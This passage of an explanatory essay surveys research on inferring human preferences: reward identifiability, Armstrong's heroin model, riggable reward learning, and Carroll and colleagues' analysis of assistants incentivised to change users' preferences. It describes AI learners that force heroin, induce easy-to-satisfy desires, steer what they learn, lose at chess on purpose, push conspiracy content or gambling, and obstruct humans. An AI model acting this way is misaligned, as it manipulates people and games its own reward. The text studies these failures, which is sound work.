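The shoppers in that model consider only the present, but Ana may be playing the cello for the sake of later evenings. This makes her rewards harder to infer from her behaviour, even if her reward function never changes. Many reward functions would lead to the same behaviour, and they can differ in many more ways than by a constant added to every reward.

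Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, sets out the result for both IRL and dynamic discrete choice, the name economists give to models that infer preferences from sequences of choices. Let s be the situation a person is in, such as how many times Ana has played, and let a be what she does. Let γ be how much she weights the next evening relative to this one. If r is her reward function, then

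r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × E[Φ(s′)]

produces exactly the same behaviour, where s′ is the situation she will be in next, E means the average over what might happen, and Φ is any bounded function of the situation. It works like a series of loans. Every evening Ana receives Φ for the situation she is in and owes the discounted Φ of the situation she moves to, which cancels what she receives the next evening. Over her whole life she gains only the first Φ, which she gets whatever she does, so her ranking of plans stays the same.

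Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that these are the only changes that leave behaviour the same, provided the observer knows γ and how actions lead from one situation to another. Even with this information and unlimited data on choices in every situation, a learner can recover the reward only up to the choice of Φ. As Kang explains, behaviour shows which action looks better in a given situation, but not how much of its appeal comes from immediate reward rather than from what it leads to.

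### Ana's early sessions

Suppose Ana follows the softmax rule with β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and an evening with a book is worth 0. If she has always liked the cello, playing is worth 1 every evening, and she plays with probability 73 per cent, as she did when the cello was worth 2 and the book 1. If she is investing, the first session is worth −1 and every later one 1.3, but the better evenings ahead are worth about 2 to her now. The cello's overall advantage is again about 1, so she takes it up on any given evening with the same probability.

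In this case her later evenings help to distinguish the two explanations. After the first session she plays on 79 per cent of evenings if she was investing and 73 per cent if she has always liked it, but an observer would need hundreds of evenings to detect that gap reliably.

Even that gap disappears if practice improves her evenings in general. Suppose each of the first ten sessions trains her ear, and she listens to music while she reads. The formula for r′ then gives rewards for this version of Ana that match the constant liking exactly.

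| Sessions so far | Constant liking: cello, book | Investment: cello, book | Chance of playing, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 73% |
| 5 | 1, 0 | 0.11, 1.11 | 73% |
| 10 or more | 1, 0 | 3.22, 2.22 | 73% |

If she is investing, the reward for playing rises from −1 to 3.22 because she has played. If her liking is constant, nothing about her changes. Her record would be the same in both cases, even if she played for the rest of her life.

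To get a single answer, the learner has to add an assumption. The usual one in economics is to fix the reward of one action in every situation. Kang's example is John Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, where the cost of a new engine is part of the model and does not have to be inferred from behaviour. For Ana, the learner might fix the reward of an evening with a book at 0 however much she has practised. Only the rewards of a constant liking would then fit her record. This excludes the investment in the table by assuming that practice never makes a reading evening better, although Kang describes fixing a reward as a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. Unlike the cost of an engine, the reward of an evening with a book can't be looked up, so the learner would be settling the question by convention.

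Adversarial IRL, a machine-learning method, instead tries to learn from the data how much of an action's appeal is reward and how much is Φ. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from a program's imitation of it, with the reward and Φ as separate parts of the classifier. Kang shows that this recovers the reward only if the reward depends on the situation and not on the action, the outcome of each action is certain, the situations are suitably connected and covered by the data, and the training reaches its exact optimum. The first condition is a serious problem in Ana's case, because the aim is to learn how much she values playing compared with reading in the same situation.

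The ambiguity does no harm if the learner only wants to predict Ana's evenings while nothing else changes, because every reward that fits gives the same predictions. It matters once circumstances change, and people often want to know the reward so they can predict what will happen then. Rawat and Rust describe a study of car ownership in Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been among the highest in the world and had varied too little for anyone to extrapolate from past changes. The researchers inferred people's preferences under the high taxes and used them to predict what would happen under lower ones.

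### What breaks the tie

Changing Ana's horizon distinguishes a fixed taste from either version of the investment. Suppose that, before she has played at all, she learns that tonight is her only chance because the cello goes back to its owner tomorrow. If she has always liked playing, she still plays with probability 73 per cent. If she was investing, she now has no future sessions to invest in, and an evening of playing is worth 1 less than a book, so she plays with probability 27 per cent. The test has to come early because, once she has put in the ten sessions in the table, playing is better than reading by 1 on either account, and she plays with probability 73 per cent even on her last evening.

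A forced break helps if practice fades, as a habit stock does. In the version where only playing improves, a break long enough to undo the practice lowers Ana's rate from 79 to 73 per cent. In the version in the table, the break doesn't change her rate, because she plays equally often at every level of practice. Announcing the break in advance is a stronger test, similar to the one with announced cigarette taxes. If Ana knows that the break will undo whatever she gains tonight, tonight is like a last evening, and a beginner who is investing will play 27 per cent of the time instead of 73.

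Random starts show whether doing the activity changes what people do later. They separate population B from populations A and C, and with enough beginners they would also reveal the difference between 79 and 73 per cent. They cannot separate the two accounts in the table, because people made to practise go on to play equally often under both. As with the gym visits, they also do not show why an effect occurs.

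The remaining option is to ask Ana whether she would rather play or read tonight if playing had no effect on later evenings. A beginner who is investing would choose the book. The question is about the immediate reward alone, which her choices mix with future rewards, but it is useful only if she can separate the two herself. Acland and Levy's participants greatly overestimated how often they would go to the gym, and in the 1999 analysis of rewards, people's reported interest changed much less than their behavior. It is safer to ask about tonight than about next year, and to compare her answer with what she does when the cello really is going back.

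## Armstrong's heroin model: a reward learner that misreads an induced desire

An AI system that acts on people as well as observing them can cause the behaviour from which it infers what they want. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built a small model in which this inference goes wrong, even though the AI assumes that nothing it does can change a person's preferences.

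### Forcing heroin or refraining

In the model, the AI can either force heroin on a person or refrain. The person then strongly or mildly seeks heroin, is indifferent to it, or mildly or strongly avoids it. These responses matter only because they show what the person wants. A person forced to take heroin will strongly seek more, and a person left alone will mildly avoid it.

The AI does not know this at first. It considers 25 possible utility functions, which serve as reward functions. Five are simple, such as "strongly dislikes heroin". In the other 20, which are compound, what the person wants depends on whether the AI has forced heroin on them. The AI's rationality model treats people as fully rational, so their response always matches their utility function. The argument needs only four of the 25.

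| What the person wants | Forcing scores | Refraining scores | Response if forced | Response if left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly likes heroin | 2 | −2 | Strongly seeks | Strongly seeks |
| Mildly dislikes it | −1 | 1 | Avoids | Avoids |
| Strongly dislikes it | −2 | 2 | Strongly avoids | Strongly avoids |
| Strongly likes it if forced, mildly dislikes it otherwise | 2 | 1 | Strongly seeks | Avoids |

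Armstrong gives the AI a sensible starting belief that heroin is bad. It assigns 45 per cent to strong dislike, 45 per cent to mild dislike and the remaining 10 per cent to everything else. The best case for forcing is that the whole 10 per cent goes to "strongly likes heroin". The expected utilities are then

forcing: 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15

refraining: 0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.15

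Some of the 10 per cent belongs to less extreme possibilities, so forcing really scores below −1.15 and refraining above 1.15. The AI refrains.

Now suppose the AI learns how people react to heroin before it acts. Only the last utility function in the table fits a fully rational person who reacts that way, so the AI becomes certain of it. Forcing now scores 2 and refraining scores 1, so the AI forces heroin on the person.

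### Why better prediction made things worse

The mistake is in the rationality model. A better one would account for the fact that forced heroin makes anybody seek more, whatever they wanted before. The AI would then learn nothing from the seeking, and would rely on the evidence that people left alone avoid heroin. Mild dislike predicts this avoidance and had a prior probability of 45 per cent. The compound utilities that also predict it had a combined prior probability of at most 10 per cent. Forcing heroin on someone would therefore score at most (0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2) / 0.55, or about −0.45, while refraining would score 1.

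Armstrong concludes that no observation can correct the rationality model, because any behaviour is rational under some sufficiently complicated utility function. He also concludes that learning to predict people better made the AI behave worse, since it had refrained from giving the person heroin before it could predict people as well. Under its own model, the AI is serving a preference that was always there, but under the better model it is replacing the person's preference with one that is easier to satisfy.

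The first conclusion assumes that the AI is certain of its rationality model. Suppose instead that it gives equal weight to both models and divides the 10 per cent evenly among the 23 remaining utility functions. The observed reactions have a probability of about 0.4 per cent if people are fully rational, because only one unlikely utility function fits, and about 47 per cent if forced heroin overrides what people want. The evidence therefore favours the better model by more than 100 to 1, but the AI can use this evidence only if that model is already among those it considers. The calculation also gives a special exception for heroin a low prior probability in the utility function and a high one in the rationality model. If the AI gave both exceptions similarly low priors, the better model would lose much of this advantage.

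### Did the drug change what the person wants?

One commenter objected that the person in the model isn't irrational, because it is reasonable to avoid heroin until you are addicted and to seek it afterwards. On this view, the drug might as well have replaced the person with somebody who has a different utility function. Armstrong answered that people do feel this is true, but that the AI would see the same behaviour whether the drug replaced the person's utility or the person had a compound utility. The AI therefore can't learn from observation which description is right, and needs a prior view about what counts as irrational. The two descriptions are as hard to separate as a changed taste and a fixed taste with a growing habit stock, but here the AI acts on one of them. Forcing heroin on the person overrode their wishes if the drug replaced their utility, but satisfied their utility if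 it was compound all along.

Another commenter imagined a drug whose only effect is to cure its own withdrawal. Suppose life without the drug is worth 0. After a first dose, life is still worth 0 with the drug but −2 without it. As in Armstrong's model, a sensible person avoids the first dose but, once forced to take it, strongly seeks the second. They do so only because having the drug is now much better than going without it. The forced dose did not improve their life, but the AI mistakes their strong seeking for a sign that it did.

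A third commenter made the same point more generally. Suppose the compound utility is reduced by 1,000 whenever the AI forces heroin, so that forcing scores −998. The person never chooses whether the AI does this, so the new utility predicts the same behaviour as the old one. The AI's choice therefore depends on how it compares forcing and not forcing, which can't be inferred from the person's behaviour. Armstrong had been treating how strongly the person seeks heroin as a measure of the reward. He accepted that the commenter had a good point and agreed that utilities need a common scale before they are compared.

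The commenter proposed a scale based on whether people try to bring the event about or prevent it. Somebody who fights off the needle shows which case they prefer, as Ana would if she begged her parents not to sign her up for the cello. This is the most useful suggestion in the discussion because it identifies evidence the model leaves out. It works less well when people cannot foresee how the activity will change them. Acland and Levy's participants could not even predict how often they would go to the gym.

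In one reply in the discussion, the AI gives somebody a single sock instead of heroin, and the person then looks for another. The formal structure is the same, but nothing bad has happened. The judgement that the AI wronged the person in the heroin case comes from what people already know about heroin.

### An AI that does not foresee the effect

A further objection was that an ordinary reward learner would not force the heroin. Suppose that it gives a 40 per cent probability to the person liking heroin. If they like it, a dose is worth 5, and if they don't, it is worth −5. No dose is worth 0 either way. Whatever the AI does, the person then states whether they like heroin, and the AI assumes that such reports are right 80 per cent of the time. A forced dose has an expected utility of

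0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−5) = −1

The report would be just as informative without the dose, so the AI refrains.

The AI refrains partly because it underestimates how likely a person forced to take heroin is to report liking it. It puts the probability at 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 44 per cent, when in fact they certainly would. If somebody else had already forced the drug on them, the AI would hear the report and raise its estimate that they like heroin to 0.32 / 0.44, about 73 per cent. The next dose would then have an expected utility of about 2.3, so the AI would give it.

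Armstrong replied that his AI can predict the effect in advance. The commenter took this to mean that the AI uses one model to predict what people will do and another to interpret it. With the same figures, the first model predicts with certainty that a forced person will report liking heroin, the second turns this report into a 73 per cent probability that the person does like it, and forcing scores 2.3 before the AI has forced anyone. The commenter objected that the two models contradict each other and that nobody had proposed building a reward learner this way.

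But Armstrong's AI does not need contradictory models. With a compound utility, it can treat people as fully rational and still predict their reactions correctly. That utility need not mention the AI, since it could depend on an unrelated event that happens exactly when the AI forces heroin on someone. The commenter also thought that a designer with a bad model of how people choose just needs to find a better one. Armstrong would agree, but he doubts that the AI could find it by watching people.

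### An agent with three buttons

Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* restates the heroin example without the drug or its associations. An agent called H can press two buttons, B(0) and B(1), and an outsider can press a third, X. H begins by pressing B(0) every turn and switches to the other button whenever the outsider presses X. After a fixed number of turns, H shuts down. This is a complete description of H, so there is nothing more to observe.

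Three reward functions fit H's behavior equally well. H may want to press B(0), in which case X overrides its wishes, as coercive brain surgery would. H may want to press B(1), in which case X frees it, perhaps from tiresome social obligations. Or X may change which button H enjoys, so that H always does what it wants.

These interpretations lead to different advice. Suppose H runs for ten turns and a helpful AI controls X. If H wants B(0), the AI should never press X. If H wants B(1), the AI should press X before the first turn. If X changes what H enjoys, H scores ten out of ten whatever the AI does. The heroin case has the same structure, with the forced dose in place of X.

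One reader replied that H has no values at all, and compared it to a pen whose tip retracts when you press a button. Armstrong answered that many human values, especially those people have not thought much about, do behave like H, because considerations of doubtful relevance push them one way or the other. The comparison with H is fair for a preference between two similar posters, but weaker for a settled dislike of heroin.

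### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit the data equally well by taking the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this does not work for preferences. They separate a person into a reward function and a "planner", a model of the person's rationality, including biases, that turns any reward function into behaviour. A planner and reward function fit the person if together they produce what the person does in every situation.

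Suppose an observer knows exactly what Ana would do in any circumstances. If some sensible account of her tastes and mistakes fits that behavior, four other accounts also fit it.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best action | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She has never made a mistake |
| Always takes the worst action | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she least wants |
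| Follows a fixed script and ignores rewards | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| The sensible planner, reversed | The sensible rewards with their signs changed | She hates everything the sensible account has her love |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces Ana's behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Adding a few lines of code to a program for the behaviour produces any of the first three pairs. The script planner, for example, is that program with an instruction to ignore its input. These three pairs are therefore about as simple as any fitting pair can be. The fourth adds only two minus signs to the sensible pair.

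"A few lines" depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent a language in which the sensible pair is a single character. The result holds for languages in which these basic operations are short. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't change the result much, because the script takes about as long to run as the behaviour it reproduces.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is more complex than the first three. They give several arguments. A sensible account must specify each bias in detail, including how much an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes what somebody will pay for chocolate or wine. What counts as a bias also varies between cultures and people, and even with the order of questions, so the account must contain information about whoever is judging as well as about Ana.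 Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple method without finding one. If the sensible pair is only 100 bits longer, a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit makes it 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times less likely.

The reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is wrong. Under the softmax rule, Ana plays on 73 per cent of evenings if the cello is worth 2, the book is worth 1 and β is 1, and also if the cello is worth −2, the book is worth −1 and β is −1. Designers of reward learners rule out the second answer by requiring β to be zero or more, which amounts to assuming that people tend to choose what they like. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, because it cannot come from observation alone.

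Even if we knew Ana's planner, the ambiguity about present and future rewards from her early cello sessions would remain. Watching her in enough different environments can reduce that ambiguity, but it can't narrow down the pairs in the table, which all fit her behavior in every environment. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares such pairs to two scientific theories that make identical predictions. A physicist can use either theory, because only the predictions matter. But an AI acting on Ana's behalf would do opposite things under the sensible rewards and the reversed ones.

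### How many assumptions are enough?

When the argument was reposted, several readers replied that ordinary assumptions easily exclude the absurd pairs. One described picking up a knife and making a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. That one example is enough to reject a reward function under which he wanted to be stabbed. Others suggested requiring the planner to be much better than random at getting what the person wants.

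Armstrong agreed that it is easy to reject any particular reward function. But he worried that a vast number would remain, many of them simpler than the sensible one, and that ruling them all out would amount to writing the sensible one by hand. He did not want to abandon inverse reinforcement learning, and said his own research tried to spell out the assumptions it needs. One critic still thought that a few natural assumptions, applied to many examples, might be good enough. Neither side showed how many assumptions are needed. The assumption that people usually pursue what they want deals with the sandwich, but it does not settle the heroin case, because the reward function "strongly likes it if forced" also makes the addict good at getting what they want.

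Looking inside the person might help reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She calls, either because she wants his money and has calculated that her cards are probably better, or because she wants him to win and has judged from his manner that he will. The calculation differs between the two cases, so somebody who could read it would know which outcome she wants. Reading the calculation requires knowing what its parts refer to, which is hard in a computer program and harder in a brain.

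They also return to manipulation, and call it "overriding" when an AI puts a person in a situation where their behaviour serves their reward function badly. Their calculation suggests that an AI may have reason to do this even if it is almost sure that the new desire is not genuine. In an invented example, leaving somebody alone is worth 10. The AI could instead give them a desire that is very easy to satisfy, which it thinks has a 1 per cent chance of being genuine. If the desire is genuine, satisfying it is worth 100. If it isn't, their life is still worth 9.5 by their real preferences. The expected value of overriding is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, about 10.4, so the AI does it. They acknowledge a fault in the definition. A person's ordinary mistakes also serve them badly, so an AI that leaves those mistakes alone counts as overriding them too, and the definition doesn't account for self-determination.

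### Learners that steer what they learn

In the heroin model, the AI treats the person's preferences as fixed. Other learners can predict that their actions will affect what they conclude. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes such a learner, which is 50% sure that it should value cakes and 50% sure that it should value deaths. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which is right before it acts.

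If the AI asks, it will make one cake or cause three deaths, depending on the answer. If it judges these outcomes by its present, undecided values, a cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5, so asking is worth 1 on average. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. Judging each outcome by the values it will hold at the time fixes this, because asking is then worth (1 + 3) / 2 = 2. But if it already knows that the answer will be "cake", asking is worth only 1, and it again doesn't ask. Armstrong's remedy is to require that no action change the AI's expected future values, just as a rational person cannot expect new evidence to move their beliefs in a particular direction.

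Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turn this into general definitions. A learning process is a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions after any sequence of actions and observations. It is riggable if the AI's choice of actions can change the average reward function it expects to learn, and unriggable otherwise. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the AI can discover but not change. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse is not always true.

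In their example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent advises. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1.

- If the parents agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact.
- If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, since the odds are even whichever parent the child asks. The child can still influence it, because the parents may disagree.
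- If the mother will certainly answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, and the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.

A riggable process can lead to a certain loss. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the child's score by 1 whichever career is right. As a future banker, the child would score 9 after asking her and 10 after asking the father. As a future doctor, the scores would be 0 and 1. Asking the father is better by either standard, yet the child asks the mother, because that leads to 9 as a banker, while asking the father leads to 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads to a certain loss of this kind, but it can still go badly wrong. For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess and rewards it for winning with that colour. If the AI can reverse the reward before the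 toss, the odds of each reward remain even, but the AI will reverse it, since losing on purpose is easier than winning.

They tested the child's problem by training a program by trial and error on a small grid with money, a stethoscope and both parents. Each step reduced the program's reward by 0.1. For comparison, they trained a second program whose right career was whatever the mother would advise, whether or not the program asked her.

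| Parents' answers | What the standard program did | Score by its own reckoning | Score by the mother's advice | Second program's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visited the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asked nobody and took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent coin tosses | Asked the father, who was nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

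The second program uses their remedy, which they explain with an envelope. If you tell an AI to maximise whatever reward somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the reward itself. If you tell it to maximise what that person would have written had you never switched it on, it can still write in the envelope, but doing so does not change its goal.

The remedy works for one version of the heroin case. In this version, the learner knows how people react and takes the behaviour it observes at face value, as a simple like or dislike. If it forces heroin on the person, it concludes that they strongly like it and scores 2. If it refrains, it concludes that they mildly dislike it and scores 1. This process is riggable, and the learner forces the drug because that scores higher. If it must instead use the preference the person would have shown if left alone, forcing scores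 −1 and refraining scores 1, so it refrains.

But the AI in Armstrong's original model is already uninfluenceable. Its compound utility is a fact about the person, and its beliefs about that fact don't depend on what it does. Requiring uninfluenceability therefore changes nothing, and the AI still forces heroin on the person. An AI that meets the 2020 definitions cannot steer what it learns, but it can still have a wrong rationality model. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want to avoid steering must decide a great deal in advance.

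## An assistant that can start a person on an activity: eight objectives compared

Armstrong's AIs go wrong because they misread what a person wants or influence what they learn about it. But suppose an assistant knows exactly how much Ana values the cello today and how much she will value it once she has played. It still has to decide whether to start her playing, and the answer depends on which of the two values it uses. Carroll and colleagues worked out how an assistant would behave under eight objectives, each a rule for combining a person's changing values into one total to maximise.

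### A model with more than one score

Programs that learn by trial and error usually work on a Markov decision process (MDP). This describes a task by its states, its actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues' Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, has a family of reward functions instead. The symbol θ stands for the person's cognitive state, which determines how they evaluate things, and the assistant's actions can change θ as well as the world. The rule for change is

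T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that the world moves from state s to s′, and the person from θ to θ′, when the assistant takes action a. The reward for that step is R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same step can have a different reward for each possible θ.

Suppose an assistant plans five of Ana's evenings. Each evening, it can either get her to play the cello or do nothing, in which case she doesn't play. Before she has played, she scores a session −2. After one session, she scores every session +3, permanently. An evening without the cello always scores 0.

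Never playing is the best plan by Ana's scores before she starts, because five sessions would total −10, but playing every evening is best by her scores afterwards, with a total of 15. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous, meaning that no plan is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

They say a policy influences Ana if it changes the probabilities of the states she passes through, compared with an inaction policy, under which the assistant always does nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence her if every policy that is best under that objective influences her. Influence includes side effects. If the assistant sends Ana to a friend's house because it is nearby, and she tries the friend's cello there, the assistant has influenced her without planning to.

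"Doing nothing" is harder to define for some systems than for others. A news feed has to show something, and Carroll and colleagues admit that the default they chose for a news feed is somewhat arbitrary.

### Bob and Derek

In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob starts out scoring this content −100 and being left alone 10. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores more of it 100 and being left alone −100. If the AI stops, Bob returns to his original state. The original Bob does not want to be shown the content even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and the conspiracy theorist wants to be shown it even if he stops being one.

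The other example, adapted from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is about a man named Derek. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life and score it −10 at every step. Derek is the reverse of Ana because he wants the activity until he takes it up.

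### Five evenings under eight objectives

Most of the eight objectives add up the scores of all the steps. They differ in which θ supplies the score.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Ana plays all five evenings | Ana never plays | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Ana as she is that evening | −2 + 4 × 3 = 10 | 0 | Starts her |
| Final reward | Ana as she is at the end | 5 × 3 = 15 | 0 | Starts her |
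| Initial reward | Ana as she was at the beginning | 5 × (−2) = −10 | 0 | Leaves her alone |
| Natural-shifts reward | Ana as she would have been that evening without the assistant | 5 × (−2) = −10 | 0 | Leaves her alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Ana as she is that evening, provided the assistant does not influence her | Not allowed | 0 | Leaves her alone |
| Myopic reward | Ana as she is that evening, with no thought for later ones | −2 on the first evening | 0 | Leaves her alone |
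| Privileged reward | Whichever Ana the designer picks | −10 or 15 | 0 | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every Ana there could be | −10 before, 15 after | 0 for both | Leaves her alone |

Under real-time reward, the assistant starts Ana immediately, because each evening of delay reduces the total reward by 3. The rationale for this objective is that the person living through a moment should judge it. Final reward relies on hindsight, since people often refine their judgements over time, but it ignores her dislike on the first evening. Even if Ana had only one evening, the assistant would start her, because by the end of it she would score the session +3.

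Initial reward looks like a safeguard, since the assistant gains nothing by changing scores it will never use. Natural-shifts reward allows for changes that would happen without the assistant. If the assistant does nothing, Ana never plays and her scores stay the same, so the two objectives give the same result here.

Under constrained real-time reward, the assistant is not allowed to change the sequence of states Ana would have gone through without it. A session on any of the first four evenings would change that sequence. A session on the fifth would affect no later evening, but it scores −2, so the assistant does nothing.

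Under myopic reward, the assistant compares −2 with 0 on the first evening and does nothing, and it faces the same comparison on the other four. If it looked one evening ahead, it would calculate −2 + 3 = 1 and start her on the activity.

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, and UD stands for "unambiguously desirable". A policy is unambiguously desirable if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could have. Among these policies, the assistant picks one that no other improves on, meaning that no other scores at least as high under every reward function and higher under at least one. Any plan that includes a session is ruled out, because it scores below 0 under the reward function Ana has before she plays. If she had been indifferent to the cello at first, scoring a session 0 instead of −2, playing every evening would have tied with inaction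 under her early reward function and beaten it 15 to 0 under her later one, so the assistant would have started her on the cello.

Some existing systems follow objectives like these, although their designers did not choose them with changing preferences in mind. Recommender systems trained over long periods on users' clicks resemble real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's state at that moment. Inverse reinforcement learning resembles initial reward if giving demonstrations does not change the person. Developers usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare finished responses and the model is trained towards those they prefer. This method resembles final reward if each word counts as a step, because people judge a response after reading all of it, but it resembles myopic reward if each response counts as a step. These matches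 depend on simplifying assumptions, including that the system can tell a person's state from what it observes.

### If a friend starts her

Five of the objectives give the same result for Ana, but their results differ if she takes up the cello without the assistant. Suppose a friend gets her to play on the first evening, whatever the assistant does, and the assistant controls only the other four evenings. By the second evening, Ana already loves playing.

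Under real-time, constrained and myopic reward, the assistant now books the cello for all four evenings, because each session is worth +3 to Ana and her state would be the same without the bookings. It does so under natural-shifts reward too, since she would have loved the cello anyway. Under initial reward each session still scores −2, so four sessions would total −8, and the assistant keeps her away from an instrument she loves. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, because the system keeps acting on the preferences measured at the start after the person has changed.

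ParetoUD gives the same result. Ana's early scores are −10 for the plan with four more sessions and −2 for the plan with only the friend's session. The longer plan therefore fails the test and the assistant does nothing, even though Ana no longer has the preferences behind those scores.

Measuring her preferences again each evening would solve the problem here, but it wouldn't always help. A person whom a system has already locked in may report the same preference again, which keeps them locked in. If Bob were a conspiracy theorist when an initial-reward system first measured his preferences, it would show him the content every day. If he somehow returned to his original state, the system would make him a conspiracy theorist again.

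Carroll and colleagues describe another case in a cooking game, where a human and a robot fill pots with onions and deliver finished soups. The human has a preference θ between 0 and 1. Each onion placed earns θ, each soup delivered earns 1 − θ, and each finished dish adds 25 points. Doing a task makes the human enjoy it more:

after an onion, θ becomes (1 + θ)/2

after a soup, θ becomes θ/2

Someone who starts at 0, caring only for deliveries, moves to 0.5 after one onion and 0.75 after two. Each soup needs three onions, so a person who loves onions can earn 2 points more per dish than one who loves deliveries. Under real-time or final reward, the robot therefore has a reason to block the plates until the human starts placing onions. Under initial reward, it has a reason to stop the human from placing any onions, even when placing one would raise the score, because a human who came to like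 onions would deliver fewer soups. These are deductions about incentives, and Carroll and colleagues did not train a robot to check them. They do show that an assistant could exploit action-induced preference change by obstructing people, without persuading them of anything.

### The same numbers with gambling

Now suppose the assistant can start Ana on online gambling instead of the cello. She scores the first evening −2 because she thinks gambling is a waste of money, but she scores every later evening of gambling +3. An evening without gambling scores 0.

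The table of calculations is the same for gambling as for the cello. Under real-time and final reward the assistant starts Ana gambling, and under five of the others it doesn't. Many people who would thank an assistant for starting them on the cello would be appalled if it started them gambling, but no objective that uses only these numbers can treat the two differently. A designer could do so with privileged reward, by choosing Ana's later scores for the cello and her earlier ones for gambling. But the designer would then be making the judgement, and would have to make one for every activity a general-purpose assistant might suggest.

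Carroll and colleagues make the argument by comparing Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When she is tired she doesn't want nudges, but once energised she wants them, even for times when she is tired. Her numbers are identical to Bob's, so if an AI should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, no single objective is right in both cases. Carroll and colleagues don't insist that nudging Diana is right, since it could be paternalistic.

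One objection is that the numbers leave out whatever makes the cases different. A longer record would probably show Ana's scores falling as her gambling debts grew. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on such omissions, but they reply that a designer can't expect to elicit everything relevant as a reward, and that a reward learner might well return similar numbers for cases people judge very differently. The objection is fair for gambling but weaker in Bob's case, since he might be a contented conspiracy theorist for the rest of his life.

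### Longer and shorter planning

Under real-time reward, the AI leaves Bob alone if it plans only one or two steps ahead, but influences him if it plans three or more. One step of influence scores −100, against 10 for leaving him alone. Two steps score 0 against 20, and three score 100 against 30.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases that meet several conditions:

- The person has only two possible reward functions, and there are finitely many situations and actions.
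- Each action has a certain outcome.
- Only a particular influencing action moves the person from the original reward function to the other one, and there is no way back.

Suppose that after the change some policy earns a higher long-run average real-time reward per step than any policy could earn without it. Then, if the system plans far enough ahead, every policy that maximizes real-time reward influences the person.

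The proof works because the loss from changing a person happens once, while the gain continues. Ana's case meets the conditions, with a long-run average of 3 after the change and at most 0 without it, and the assistant starts her if it plans at least two evenings ahead. If she hated the first session and scored it −100, the assistant would still start her if it planned at least 35 evenings ahead, since −100 + 34 × 3 = 2. The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case, because he can change back, but the arithmetic for him comes out the same way.

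Planning over a short horizon is also dangerous because it ignores the later harm that influence can do. In an invented example, a sensational video is worth 2 to Ana tonight but leaves her disillusioned, which makes each later evening worth 1 less. A system that maximizes only tonight's value shows her the video. One that maximizes the total over five evenings doesn't, because the video's net effect is 2 − 4 = −2. Carroll and colleagues use clickbait as their example and note that avoiding it was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning. But a longer horizon might also make it worthwhile to build up addictive viewing, a strategy that a system with a short horizon could not discover.

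The incentive to influence a person need not rise or fall steadily as the system plans further ahead. In one of the paper's constructed cases, leaving a person alone gives a reward of 1 per step, while influencing them gives −10 on each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influencing them gives the higher total reward if the system plans between 6 and 15 steps ahead, but not if it plans fewer or more.

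It can also be unclear how far ahead a system plans. A recommender may choose each video separately, by predicting how long the user will go on watching in that session. If its operators repeatedly retrain it on the data it produces, then under idealised conditions its choices converge on those of a system that plans for the whole session.

### Where each objective fails

The verdicts change again with a different activity or person. This table gives the best policies that Carroll and colleagues calculated for Bob, Derek and a clickbait case where the alternative is ordinary news. It leaves out privileged reward, whose result depends on the designer's choice, and assumes nobody has influenced Bob beforehand.

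| Objective | Bob | Derek | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Shows him conspiracies | Leaves him alone | Shows news until the last step |
| Final reward | Shows him conspiracies | Pushes him to be a poet | Shows news |
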